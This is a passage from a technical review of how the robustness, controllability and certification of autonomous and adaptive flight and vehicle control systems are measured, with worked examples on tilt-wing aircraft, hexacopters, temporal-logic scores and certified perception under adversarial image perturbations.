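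M describes the closed loop, and Δ is a matrix of the uncertainties, scaled so that a size of 1 corresponds to the largest errors the engineers expect. The value 1/μ is the factor by which all the expected errors could grow before some combination of them made the loop unstable. This measure applies to linear models, so it doesn't solve the problem of the transition. Gregory and colleagues call the question of which additional metrics would be appropriate "wide open".

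*Stability and Robustness of a Tandem Tilt-Wing VTOL*, a simulation study from the German Aerospace Center by Milz, May and colleagues, shows how much robustness depends on the manoeuvre. The aircraft has two tilting wings, eight propellers and a controller that doesn't learn. The value of 1/μ was at least 4.3 in hover, 1.8 in a transition flown at constant speeds, and 1.47 in cruise, where aerodynamic uncertainty has the most influence. The aircraft remained stable throughout when it accelerated at 0.1 g, but when it decelerated at 0.1 g, the loop was unstable between about 13 and 23 metres per second. During deceleration, the wings met the air at high angles without the helpful propeller airflow they have during acceleration.

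At a gentler 0.05 g, the loop became stable again at the same speeds, so a chart of margins against airspeed alone would mislead a certifier. Milz and colleagues say the aircraft has "some margin" at 0.05 g, but the value they report for 1/μ is only just above 0.9. A value below 1 doesn't guarantee stability against all the errors they assumed, although their bounds are conservative and the true value may be higher. Their method examines one moment of the manoeuvre at a time, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft could pass through the unstable range before the error became dangerous.

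### Scoring a flight against its task

Signal temporal logic measures performance against the task itself, so it needs no reference model. It is a formal language for requirements about signals over time, built from simple comparisons and words such as "always" and "eventually". Besides deciding whether a recorded flight met a requirement, it gives a score ρ for how far the flight was from the boundary between meeting it and missing it. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives the usual rules, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still follows in essentials:

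- For "h is at least 3,000", the score is h − 3,000.
- For "always", it is the lowest score during the stated period.
- For "eventually", it is the highest.
- For two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of the two scores.

Suppose that an aircraft at 2,000 feet must reach at least 3,000 feet within 60 seconds and must not exceed 3,200 feet at any time in the first 90. The score is

ρ = min[ max(h − 3,000) up to 60 s, min(3,200 − h) up to 90 s ]

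Three flights, with the altitude in feet recorded every 15 seconds, score as follows:

| Flight | 0 s | 15 s | 30 s | 45 s | 60 s | 75 s | 90 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,850 | 3,040 | 3,100 | 3,060 | +40 |
| Slow climb | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 2,750 | 2,980 | 3,080 | 3,050 | −20 |
| Fast climb | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,950 | 3,150 | 3,190 | 3,080 | 3,010 | +10 |

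The steady climb is 40 feet above the target at the deadline and stays at least 100 feet below the ceiling, so its score is 40, the smaller of the two margins. The fast climb arrives much earlier but comes within 10 feet of the ceiling. The slow climb misses the target by 20 feet. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that a positive score means the flight met the requirement and a negative score means it didn't. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), the size of the score is a cautious estimate of how far the recorded signal could change before the verdict changed. For example, the steady climb would still succeed with any altitude error of less than 40 feet at any or all of the recorded moments.

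A score in feet is a poor measure of lateness. The slow climb scores −20 and reaches 3,000 feet about 3 seconds after the deadline, but an aircraft climbing at one foot per second would be 20 seconds late with the same score. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, which measures the slack in time rather than feet. A certifier who cares about both altitude and timing would need both scores.

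The lowest-value rule also makes the score depend on a single moment. A flight that touches 3,190 feet once scores the same as one that stays there for half a minute, so some researchers prefer to average over time. The rule is also hard to apply when the requirements have different units. If the aircraft must also keep its bank angle below 30 degrees and reaches 25, the margins are 40 feet and 5 degrees, which can't be compared until someone decides how many feet equal one degree. That choice can change the ranking of two successful flights, but it can't make a failed flight count as successful.

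The score describes one flight, so it doesn't measure how robust the controller is. An aircraft could complete the steady climb with 40 feet to spare even if a few more milliseconds of delay in its control loop would make it unstable. Many papers still call the score "robustness", but *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls it a satisfaction value to distinguish it from tolerance of changes in the system.

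Engineers can connect the two by changing the system and measuring how the score changes. For example, the bank-angle autopilot with a gain of 3 might have to keep the aircraft within half a degree of level from 2 seconds after a gust tips it 2 degrees. The score is 0.50 degrees with no added delay, 0.38 with 0.20 seconds, 0.04 with 0.25 and −0.42 with 0.30. The autopilot therefore fails its task when the added delay passes about 0.25 seconds, well before it becomes unstable at 0.42. If the delay margin is defined as the added delay at which the task fails, the task requirement replaces the arbitrary threshold for instability. This margin depends on the gust, so after a 4-degree tilt the same autopilot fails at about 0.22 seconds, though its stability limit is still 0.42.

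## What does controllability mean, and how is it measured?

An aircraft may fail a task because its controller is poor or because it can no longer do the task under any controller. Engineers use "controllability" to describe whether the aircraft itself is capable of the task. Certification documents use the word for three different properties: whether any command can steer the plant to a given state, how much force and moment the actuators can still produce, and whether a person can keep the vehicle under control.

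### The rank test and the Gramian

Rudolf Kalman's test, from 1960, gives the mathematical property a yes or no answer. A linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with n states is controllable if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. B contains the directions in which a command pushes the state at once, and AB contains those that the push reaches through the plant's own motion.

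An aircraft's bank angle φ and roll rate p follow φ̇ = p and ṗ = bu, where u is the aileron deflection and b is the roll acceleration per unit of deflection. The columns of the controllability matrix are (0, b) and (b, 0), which are independent unless b is zero. An aircraft that has lost 99 per cent of its aileron effect therefore passes the rank test, just as an intact one does.

The controllability Gramian measures how hard it is to reach a state within a time T:

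W(T) = ∫ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt, from 0 to T

The minimum effort needed to drive the plant from zero to a state x_f, measured as the integral of u², is x_fᵀW⁻¹x_f. For a state of length 1, the most difficult direction requires an effort of 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of W. For the rolling aircraft and T = 1 second, λ_min is 0.066b². If b falls by 99 per cent, λ_min becomes 10,000 times smaller, and the commands must be 100 times larger to reach the same state.

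The Gramian therefore reflects the damage, but it has weaknesses as a certification metric. If an engineer measures the bank angle in degrees and leaves the roll rate in radians per second, λ_min almost quadruples although the aircraft is the same. The result also depends on T. Most importantly, the formula doesn't limit u, so the command it produces can be 100 times larger than before even if the aileron was already near the end of its travel.

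### Authority within the actuators' limits

The effect of a limit is easiest to see in the unstable plant

ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ U

This plant passes the rank test for any command limit U above zero. But if x is greater than U, even a full opposing command leaves ẋ positive, and x grows without bound. Only states with |x| below U can recover, so halving U halves that region. The one-neuron controller discussed earlier ran this plant with commands of less than 2, and its region of attraction reached 1.915. No controller with that limit could have a region extending past 2, so this one was close to the largest possible.

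A jammed actuator can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose two identical surfaces each provide U/2 and one jams halfway. The other can still provide U/2, but in one direction half of that goes to opposing the jammed surface. The plant can therefore recover from errors of up to U/4 on one side and 3U/4 on the other.

An aircraft needs moments about three axes at once, so a single number can't describe its control authority. Durham's attainable moment set describes it as every combination of roll, pitch and yaw moments that the actuators can produce within their limits. In *Controllability-Informed Distributed Electric Propulsion Aircraft Design Using Probabilistic Attainable Moment Sets*, Demir, Cunis and colleagues (2026) use this set to size the tail of a regional aircraft whose many propellers can help it yaw. They subtract the deflection needed for steady flight from the available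 travel, since a surface already holding the nose up has less left for manoeuvres. They also divide the moments by the moments of inertia to get angular accelerations.

The size of the set doesn't show whether it is big enough. For that, Demir and colleagues compare it with a required set taken from a reference aircraft of adequate authority. In one direction that combines roll and yaw, one of their designs can produce 101 degrees per second squared and needs 50. Because their aerodynamic model is approximate, they repeat the calculation with random errors in the effectiveness of each surface and in the inertia, and calculate a margin for every direction:

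z = (average attainable − required) / standard deviation of the attainable

If the standard deviation in that direction were 20, the margin would be 2.6. The aircraft is closest to falling short on the combination of axes with the smallest z. The optimiser searches for the lightest aircraft whose smallest z is at least zero, which suits early design but is too lenient for approval. At z = 0, the average aircraft only just meets the requirement, so about half of the random cases miss it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, limiting the chance of falling short in that direction to one in a thousand requires a z of about 3.1.

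### Safe manoeuvre envelopes

A moment set describes one instant in one flight condition. Whether the aircraft can still recover depends on its speed, height and attitude, and on the time available. A safe manoeuvre envelope is the set of all states from which some sequence of commands keeps the aircraft safe. In the one-state plant, it is the interval from −U to U. Engineers compute such envelopes as reachable sets, working backwards from the states that the aircraft must reach and assuming the worst disturbances. This computation assumes the best possible controller, unlike the reachability proofs for a particular neural network.

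Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, compute the envelope from which an aircraft without propulsion can still reach a landing site. Most earlier work treated every state as either safe or unsafe. In an emergency, though, a pilot may reasonably overload a component for a few seconds to reach the runway. They therefore divide the states into nominal, degraded and critical. The aircraft may never enter a critical state, and it may spend time in degraded states only while the accumulated cost stays within a budget Q:

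∫ ℓ(t, x) dt ≤ Q

The cost ℓ is zero in nominal states and can rise with the severity of the others.

The budget changes the envelope substantially even in the one-state plant. Let U = 1, call states up to 0.5 nominal, and add a cost of 1 for each second spent beyond that. With a budget of zero, the aircraft must start within 0.5. A budget of half a second extends the envelope to 0.70, one second extends it to 0.82, and an unlimited budget extends it to 1. The actuators are the same in every case, so two manufacturers who choose different budgets can report different envelopes for identical aircraft. Mballo and colleagues prove that a stricter cost never enlarges the envelope, and give an algorithm that finds the least strict cost that still meets a stated safety requirement. A certifier would have to approve the requirement as well as the calculation.

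The point-mass model leaves out the aircraft's rotation, so the envelope can't show whether a damaged tail could hold the attitude the glide needs. The paper also notes that damage can change the aerodynamics and shift the centre of gravity in ways that are hard to predict, so an envelope computed before the flight may no longer apply when the crew needs it.

### Hexacopters that lose a rotor

A hexacopter is a helicopter with six rotors in a ring. Each rotor can push up but not down, and its drag twists the craft opposite to its spin. The usual layout is PNPNPN, where P is a clockwise rotor and N an anticlockwise one. Swapping the directions of rotors 2 and 3 gives PPNNPN.

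Du, Quan and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure*, tested both layouts with each rotor stopped in turn. They measure authority by the radius of the largest ball, centred on the forces needed for hover, that fits inside the attainable set of thrust and moments. A positive radius means that the craft can push in every direction from hover. The model has eight states, so full rank is 8:

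| Stopped rotor | Rank | Authority index, PNPNPN | Authority index, PPNNPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 1 or 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 or 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 or 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rank test passes every case, but the PNPNPN craft becomes uncontrollable whichever rotor stops. If rotor 1 stops, the equations for the pitch moment M and the yaw moment N combine into

N/k − 2M/r = 3f₄

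k is the twist per unit of lift, r is the length of each arm, and f₄ is the lift of rotor 4, which sits opposite the failed one. Hovering requires both moments to be zero, so rotor 4 must stop too, and the craft balances on the remaining four. Because f₄ can't be negative, if countering a gust requires a negative value of N/k − 2M/r, no combination of rotor speeds can provide it. The rank test assumes that every input can push both ways. Du and colleagues add that measures based on the Gramian fail here too.

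In the PPNNPN layout, losing rotor 1 leaves rotors 2, 3, 5 and 6, which form an ordinary quadrotor. But when all six rotors work, this layout's authority index is 24 per cent lower. The index's sign is more informative than its magnitude because the index mixes newtons of thrust with newton-metres of moment.

The zeros in the table cover two different conditions. If rotor 5 of the PPNNPN craft stops, the moments balance only when rotors 2, 3 and 6 stop as well. Rotors 1 and 4 can together lift only 12.25 newtons, and the craft weighs 15.0 newtons, so it can't hover without spinning or tipping. The verdict of "uncontrollable" is right, but by the paper's definition the index should be negative. The formula gives zero because it takes the smallest distance to any of the planes that bound the set, and the hover point lies on one of those planes.

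*Octocopter Design* (2022) concludes the opposite, that both layouts tolerate the failure of any one motor. It tests whether the craft can achieve a reference of level hover with no moments, which the PNPNPN craft can only just do. A certifier who reads "controllable after one failure" therefore needs to know which definition of controllability was used and how strong the motors are.

A craft that fails the full test may still land safely if it gives up control of some of its motion. Du, Quan and Cai (2013), in *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters*, let the PNPNPN craft spin freely and control only its height, roll and pitch. They prove that this works if each rotor can lift more than 5/18 (about 28 per cent) of the craft's weight. Each rotor on their prototype could lift 41 per cent. When they shut off rotor 2 in a real flight, the craft stayed level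 while an operator landed it by remote control. In simulation, a craft whose rotors could each lift only 27 per cent went out of control.

That threshold depends partly on their software. Their method of dividing the work among the rotors requires each rotor to be able to lift 5/18 of the aircraft's weight. But five rotors can balance roll and pitch while lifting up to four times one rotor's maximum, so a better division would require only a quarter. It would have saved the simulated aircraft, which had enough physical control authority but crashed because its software didn't use it.

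### Whether a person can keep control

Airworthiness rules base controllability on what a pilot can manage. Wilkinson and colleagues quote the US rule on dynamic stability, which requires the pilot to be able to control sideways oscillations without exceptional skill. The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024), an advisory circular on flight control failures, applies the same idea to an aircraft with a jammed control surface. The crew must be able to continue controlled flight and land at an airport without exceptional skill or strength, which the circular defines as more than the average pilot has.

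The Cooper-Harper scale also separates controllable from uncontrollable aircraft. In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) have the pilot first decide whether the aircraft is controllable in the task. If it isn't, the pilot gives it a 10, the worst rating. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that the pilot can keep control but the aircraft is unacceptable for its purpose. Controllability depends on the task, so an aircraft may be controllable in cruise but uncontrollable in a crosswind landing.

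ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, puts numbers on human controllability. For each hazardous failure, the manufacturer estimates how many drivers or other people in traffic could avoid harm:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99 per cent can usually avoid harm |
| C2 | Between 90 and 99 per cent can |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 per cent can |

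The class then helps set how strict the development process must be. The process can be less strict when drivers are more able to avoid harm after a failure. For a failure that could kill and can arise in common driving situations, C3 leads to the strictest level, D, and C1 leads to the more moderate level B.

Most of that credit disappears when nobody is on board. A driverless car can count only on other road users, so many failures that were C1 become C3. An aircraft without a pilot has nobody to supply the "exceptional skill". A remote pilot can supply some of it, but the delay in the radio link uses up time in which the aircraft could recover. Without a remote pilot, we can still measure the set of states from which the damaged aircraft can recover, and the share of that set that the installed controller can handle. Neither measure covers a pilot's ability to notice that the aircraft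 feels wrong and change the plan, perhaps by choosing a longer runway, so an unmanned aircraft needs another way to detect that its control authority has shrunk.

Existing rules require that knowledge for safety. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.671* (2024), an airliner must alert its crew whenever the primary controls are near the limit of their authority. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer moves the control surfaces, so the stick's position may not show how much travel is left. The Federal Register (2014) contains an earlier version of the alert rule, written for Bombardier's BD-500 series. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) also requires a clear warning of any failure in these systems that would be unsafe if the pilot didn't know about it.

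### How adaptation hides the loss

Cooper and Harper call the pilot an adaptive controller and warn that a pilot can get nearly the same performance from very different aircraft by working harder. Performance measurements may then not show a real difference between the aircraft. An adaptive flight controller causes the same problem.

Let damage multiply the effect of the actuator by λ, so that ẋ = x + λu with |u| ≤ 1. An adaptive controller that has learned λ can command u = −2x/λ, which makes ẋ = −x whatever the value of λ. A gust then pushes x to 0.2:

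| Effectiveness λ | Error after 1 second | Largest command, share of limit | Largest recoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.074 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.074 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.29, growing | 100% | 0.15 |

The tracking error is identical after the actuator has lost half its effect (λ = 0.5) and only slightly worse after it has lost 70 per cent, but with further loss the plant diverges. Small-signal gain and delay margins don't change with λ either, because the higher gain exactly offsets the weaker actuator. The size of the commands is a warning only when something disturbs the aircraft. At λ = 0.5, a gust a tenth as strong would use only 8 per cent of the limit.

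Adaptation still helps in this example. If λ fell to 0.3 and the controller kept its old gain, the error would grow from 0.2 and pass the recoverable limit after one second. Learning, if fast enough, lets the aircraft use its remaining control authority, but it can't change the limit in the last column. Designers sometimes make assumptions that ignore this limit. For example, *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) models damage as an unknown change in control effectiveness, but justifies one of its assumptions by noting that the nominal aircraft is meant to be fully controllable, whereas a certifier needs to know whether the damaged aircraft is.

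van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, observed hidden damage in real flights. They cut the tips off the propeller blades of a small quadrotor and flew it 247 times with 0, 10 or 15 per cent of the blade missing. At 10 per cent, its flight closely followed that of the undamaged craft. At 15 per cent it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently.

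Those losses may have happened despite sufficient control authority. The damaged blades shook the sensors, and the vibration fed back through the controller until the rotor speeds oscillated and the craft flew away upwards. A similar quadrotor, whose software relied less on its accelerometers, could hover with 55 per cent damage. The second craft had a human pilot and only hovered, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the 30 per cent limit came more from the first controller than from the propellers.

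### Estimating authority in flight

In the talk *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) drew a health-monitoring system beside a learning flight controller, with the label "Make Controllability Assessment" and a question mark. Recent work provides parts of that assessment.

van Beers and colleagues look for a warning sign that needs no model of the aircraft. A system close to instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the one before it. They measured this resemblance, called lag-1 autocorrelation, in the rotor speeds. It rose with damage, but the distributions overlapped. A value from a craft with 10 per cent damage exceeded one from an undamaged craft 59 per cent of the time, where chance alone would give 50. At 15 per cent damage, the figure was 76 per cent. That is clear evidence of a trend over many flights but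 a weak alarm for any one of them. The method also needs a healthy reference, and it doesn't measure how far away the limit is.

Other researchers estimate the condition of the actuators themselves. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) rates each of 11 actuators from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (full health) and uses these ratings to allocate control among them during the transition from hover to cruise. In *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026), the software compares predicted accelerations with measured ones. In one test, the rudder stuck at a fixed angle after 1.5 seconds. Once the prediction error passed a threshold, the software relearned the effect of each control surface and shifted control to the healthy ones, and tracking recovered after a short transient.

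Both methods aim to keep the aircraft flying, but a certifier could also use their estimates to assess controllability. A flight computer could use each actuator's current effectiveness and limits to recalculate the attainable moment set, then compare it with the moments required for the rest of the flight. The calculation by Demir and colleagues would provide a margin for errors in the estimates.

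The actuator limits are harder to learn than the effectiveness. The FAA circular lists failures that restrict how far a surface can move, such as a foreign object in the mechanism. A surface with half its travel blocked responds normally to small commands, so an estimator that uses only those responses would miss the blockage. The fault would then show up only when the aircraft needed the blocked travel, unless the controller deliberately tested the full travel beforehand or a sensor could detect the obstruction.

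## Can the margins of perception, planning and control be combined?

Most of the margins discussed so far assume that the controller receives the plant's true state. But in an autonomous vehicle, a perception layer, often a neural network, has to estimate where the vehicle and the obstacles are using cameras and other sensors. A planner uses these estimates to choose a path, and the controller follows it. Engineers judge perception by its error rate, planning by the risk of collision, and control by gain and delay margins. They usually calculate each of these figures by assuming that the other layers work correctly.

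### Errors that arrive together

Suppose that a camera network supplies the state to the one-neuron controller from earlier, with an error e:

ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x + e)

A constant error affects stability in the same way as a constant disturbance of the same size, so the controller tolerates a constant error of up to 0.533. The network produces ten estimates a second. In a 30-second test, 270 of its 300 estimates are exact and 30 are wrong by 1. The average error is 0.1, less than a fifth of the constant error the controller tolerates.

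If one wrong estimate arrives each second, the state never moves more than about 0.26 from its target. If all 30 arrive in a row, perhaps because low sun blinds the camera for three seconds, the state leaves the region of attraction after 2.2 seconds. It then diverges even if every later estimate is exact. The network's average error and the controller's margins are the same in both cases. The second case is more realistic because successive video frames look almost alike, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next.

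### Contracts between layers

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. Two layers fit together if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. In the example, the controller's contract could assume that the error never exceeds 0.4 and guarantee that a state starting within 0.86 of the target stays within 0.86. The planner could then keep at least 0.86 away from obstacles. An average error of 0.1 doesn't imply that the error never exceeds 0.4, so an engineer who writes out the contracts will find the mismatch before the vehicle moves.

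A network that is sometimes wrong by 1 can't meet that contract, but the controller can work with a weaker one. If each burst of errors of up to 1 lasts no longer than a second and is followed by at least four seconds of exact estimates, a state that starts at the target stays within 1.3 of it. To check this assumption, a tester has to measure how long errors last in continuous video, and counting wrong answers in separate images would not be enough.

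*High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2022) proposes contracts for vehicles with learned components. A robustness contract requires a network to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, and Nuzzo shows an image for which a network breaks its contract. A stochastic contract allows a guarantee to fail with a stated probability, and engineers can combine the probabilities for several sensors into one for the whole perception system. The slides give no failure rate for a complete vehicle.

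The result of combining probabilities depends on whether failures are assumed to be independent. A vehicle might rely on the majority of three sensors, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. If the sensors fail independently, at least two fail together 0.03 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, for example because fog blinds all three, this rises to 1 per cent. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can guarantee only that at least two sensors fail together at most 1.5 per cent of the time, which is a weaker guarantee than a single sensor gives.

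### From a certified image to a safe speed

For some quantities, perception can supply a proven interval instead of an error rate. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, used such an interval as the uncertainty set of an L1 adaptive controller that steers a car. The uncertain quantity was cornering stiffness, the sideways force that a tyre produces for a given slip angle, which is lower on a slippery road. Their method works as follows:

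1. A network classifies the weather or the road surface from a camera image.
2. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer, a technique called randomised smoothing.
3. A table converts the answer into an interval of stiffness, such as 20,000 to 40,000 newtons per radian for snow.
4. The controller treats the interval as its uncertainty and finds the highest speed at which it still meets the L1 stability condition.

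Smoothing limits how much an attacker can achieve by altering the image. If v is the standard deviation of the noise, P_a the probability of the most common answer and P_b that of the likeliest unsafe one, the answer stays safe for any alteration of total size up to

τ = (v/2) [Φ⁻¹(P_a) − Φ⁻¹(P_b)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With v = 0.25, P_a = 0.99 and P_b = 0.01, τ is 0.58. An answer counts as safe if it names a road at least as slippery as the real one.

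Yang and colleagues tested the method on images from the Carla driving simulator and from two sets of real road images, RTK and RobotCar. They also tried a version that estimates the stiffness directly and smooths it by taking the median. The attacks tried to make the car drive too fast, and a higher instability score is worse:

| Images | Classifier accuracy, normal | Accuracy under attack | Instability, unprotected classifier | Instability, smoothed classifier | Instability, smoothed estimate |
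|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 98.6% | 0% | 200 | 6.36 | 0 |
| RTK | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 18.99 | 0 |
| RobotCar | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 6.82 | 0 |

The smoothed-classifier scores are for the noise level that worked best on each set of images. Some instability remained, so either some alterations were larger than the certificate allowed or the network had misread the road before the attack. Direct estimation removed all the instability, but the car drove more slowly, at 16.8 on the Carla images compared with 29.4 for the unattacked classifier. The unprotected estimator was just as slow without an attack, so smoothing did not cause the slowdown.

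The proof for the classifier has a gap between perception and control. The controller's theorem requires the interval to contain the true stiffness, but smoothing guarantees only a safe answer, and "snow" counts as safe on a sunny road. The snow interval ends at 40,000, while the true stiffness on that road is at least 80,000, so the theorem doesn't apply. The car may well be stable at the lower speed, but this hasn't been proved.

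The theorem for direct estimation has a different problem, because it calculates the interval from the unaltered image, which a car under attack doesn't have. Engineers could fix this by calculating the interval from the altered image and widening both ends by the network's largest error on clean images, but they would still need to know that error. Yang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers alterations of any size, but larger alterations widen the interval, and eventually the car has to stop.

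The certified alterations are also tiny compared with the changes that fog or dusk makes to an image. The largest reported value of τ is about 2.3. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common size for such networks, a uniform brightening of 1.5 levels out of 255 reaches that limit. The certificate therefore covers small deliberate alterations but not distribution shift, in which the vehicle meets conditions that differ from its training data.

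### Ontological robustness

Planners often describe uncertainty with probability distributions, while a controller's certificate may be a delay margin or a fixed bound. *Ontological Robustness for Certification of Layered Autonomy Architectures*, a talk abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, calls this mismatch an ontology challenge. It proposes giving L1 controllers distributional guarantees that any probability-based planner could use. In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) prefer distributions to worst-case bounds because learned components work well on average over their training data, and a worst-case bound discards information about which errors are likely.

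The common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The version used here takes the root mean square of the distance moved. A robot that is always 0.3 metres from its predicted position therefore has the same Wasserstein distance, 0.3 metres, as one that is exactly where predicted 99 per cent of the time and 3 metres off the other 1 per cent.

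Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, join a planner and a controller in three steps:

1. A theorem gives a radius ρ_x, and the L1 controller keeps the robot's true distribution within that distance of the one its model predicts.
2. Sensor samples of the moving obstacles give a second radius, ρ_z, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.
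3. The planner adds the two radii. It accepts a path only if the collision risk stays below a limit β for every distribution within ρ_x + ρ_z of the predicted one.

They simulated a robot that moves in a plane among moving obstacles, with forces and noise missing from the planner's model. They set β at 5 per cent and ran each of four paths 100 times. A failure was a collision, a numerical breakdown or a moment when the planner found no acceptable path:

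| Path | Failures with a perfect model | Failures with model errors, no L1 | Failures with model errors and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

The planner was the same in every case, so the improvement came from the controller. One run in a hundred failed on the spiral, although the paper describes failures as eliminated on all four paths. It doesn't compare the L1 controller with a fixed one of similar gain, so the critics' question of whether the adaptation was necessary remains open. It also doesn't directly test the certificate, because Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified radii and then tuned them to make the robot less cautious.

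The guarantee of a 95 per cent probability of safety applies to each planning instant separately, and only to instants at which the planner finds a path. If the robot had an independent 5 per cent risk of collision at each of 20 instants, its chance of at least one collision would be 64 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot, although pedestrians and other drivers would.

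Certification would demand much smaller risks, and there the bounds become too loose to use. Suppose the model predicts the clearance from the nearest collision with certainty, measured over the combined positions of robot and obstacle. The planner then needs a clearance of

ρ / √β

where ρ is the combined radius. The radii in the simulations were 0.02 to 0.04. With ρ = 0.04 and a risk of 5 per cent, the required clearance is 0.18, but for a risk of one in a million it is 40. The planner has to allow for the possibility that all the error is concentrated in one rare, large deviation. A version of the distance that gives more weight to large deviations reduces this factor, but it also increases the radius.

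The common measure also leaves out the delay margin. In the earlier pitch-rate example with very fast adaptation, making the L1 filter ten times wider cuts the largest error from 0.11 to 0.017 but also cuts the delay margin from 0.19 to 0.03 seconds. A planner that receives only the controller's error bound would treat this as an improvement. In *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation*, Hovakimyan (2021) lists time-delay margin separately from performance among the certificates that a safety controller must provide, and a certifier would still need both the delay margin and the performance bound.

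Other work applies the same certificate to different planners and policies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) uses it in a planner that shapes the spread of the vehicle's possible positions. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, add it to a policy that learns from an expert's demonstrations. The expected distance between the real trajectory and the expert's is then at most

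ρ_policy + ρ_L1

The policy's share comes from imperfect imitation, and the controller's share from disturbances and model errors. In a simulation with four states and 20 training trajectories, the learned policy alone became unstable when the plant differed from the model. With the L1 controller added, it stayed stable over 100 trajectories.

The policy's bound can grow much faster than the controller's when a certifier asks for more confidence. Reducing the permitted probability of failure by a factor of ten can increase the policy's bound tenfold, and offsetting that increase takes roughly ten times as much training data. The sum of the two bounds also measures the vehicle only against the recorded demonstrations, and assumes that the learned model reproduces them almost perfectly.

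Neither demonstration includes a camera. Both papers leave learned perception to later work, and Hakobyan and colleagues assume that the sensors provide true samples of the obstacles' positions. The framework therefore combines planning and control, but it does not yet include a perception network whose errors can last three seconds.

### Error rates in a Markov model

The DeepDECS method starts from the perception network's measured error rates. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) apply it in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* to decisions such as whether to proceed or wait, not to continuous steering. They demonstrate it in simulation on a mobile robot that must avoid collisions and on a car that must keep its driver attentive.

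The robot travels between waypoints, and at each one a network predicts whether another moving machine is on a collision course. The software checks each prediction, for example by testing whether the network's confidence is at least 80 per cent and whether small changes to the input would alter the answer. Two checks divide the test data into four groups, and the software measures the error rates in each. It puts those rates into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and searches for rules for when the robot should proceed or wait. The rules must give at least a 90 per cent chance of completing the journey without a collision. Among those that do, the software looks for the best compromises between safety and journey time.

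This gives the certifier a figure for the whole task, and the controller can be more cautious after predictions that fail the checks. But a Markov chain assumes that, given the current state, each error is independent of earlier ones. Suppose a robot passes ten waypoints, with a 30 per cent chance at each that another machine is on a collision course. If the network misses 5 per cent of these machines and the robot proceeds whenever it sees no danger, its chance of finishing without a collision is 0.985¹⁰, or 86 per cent, which is too low. Requiring two clear predictions in a row appears to cut the miss rate to 0.25 per cent and raise the chance to 99 per cent. But if the second image is almost the same as the first, the network will probably repeat its mistake, and the true chance stays near 86 per cent.

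Engineers can add states that record earlier errors to the chain, but they then have to measure how often one error follows another. The rates must also come from data that represent the robot's operating conditions, as Calinescu and colleagues require. In the single-look version, a miss rate of 3 per cent in daylight would give a 91 per cent chance of a collision-free journey and meet the requirement. If the rate doubled at dusk, the chance would fall to 83 per cent, even with the same Markov model and robot rules.

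## Do good metrics predict success at mission tasks?

A collision probability, a delay margin or a tracking error is useful to a certifier only if vehicles with better values also do their tasks better. Aircraft engineers have been checking this link the longest. They measure an aircraft's handling qualities, the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can fly a task, and compare the measurements with test pilots' ratings.

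### Predicted and assigned levels

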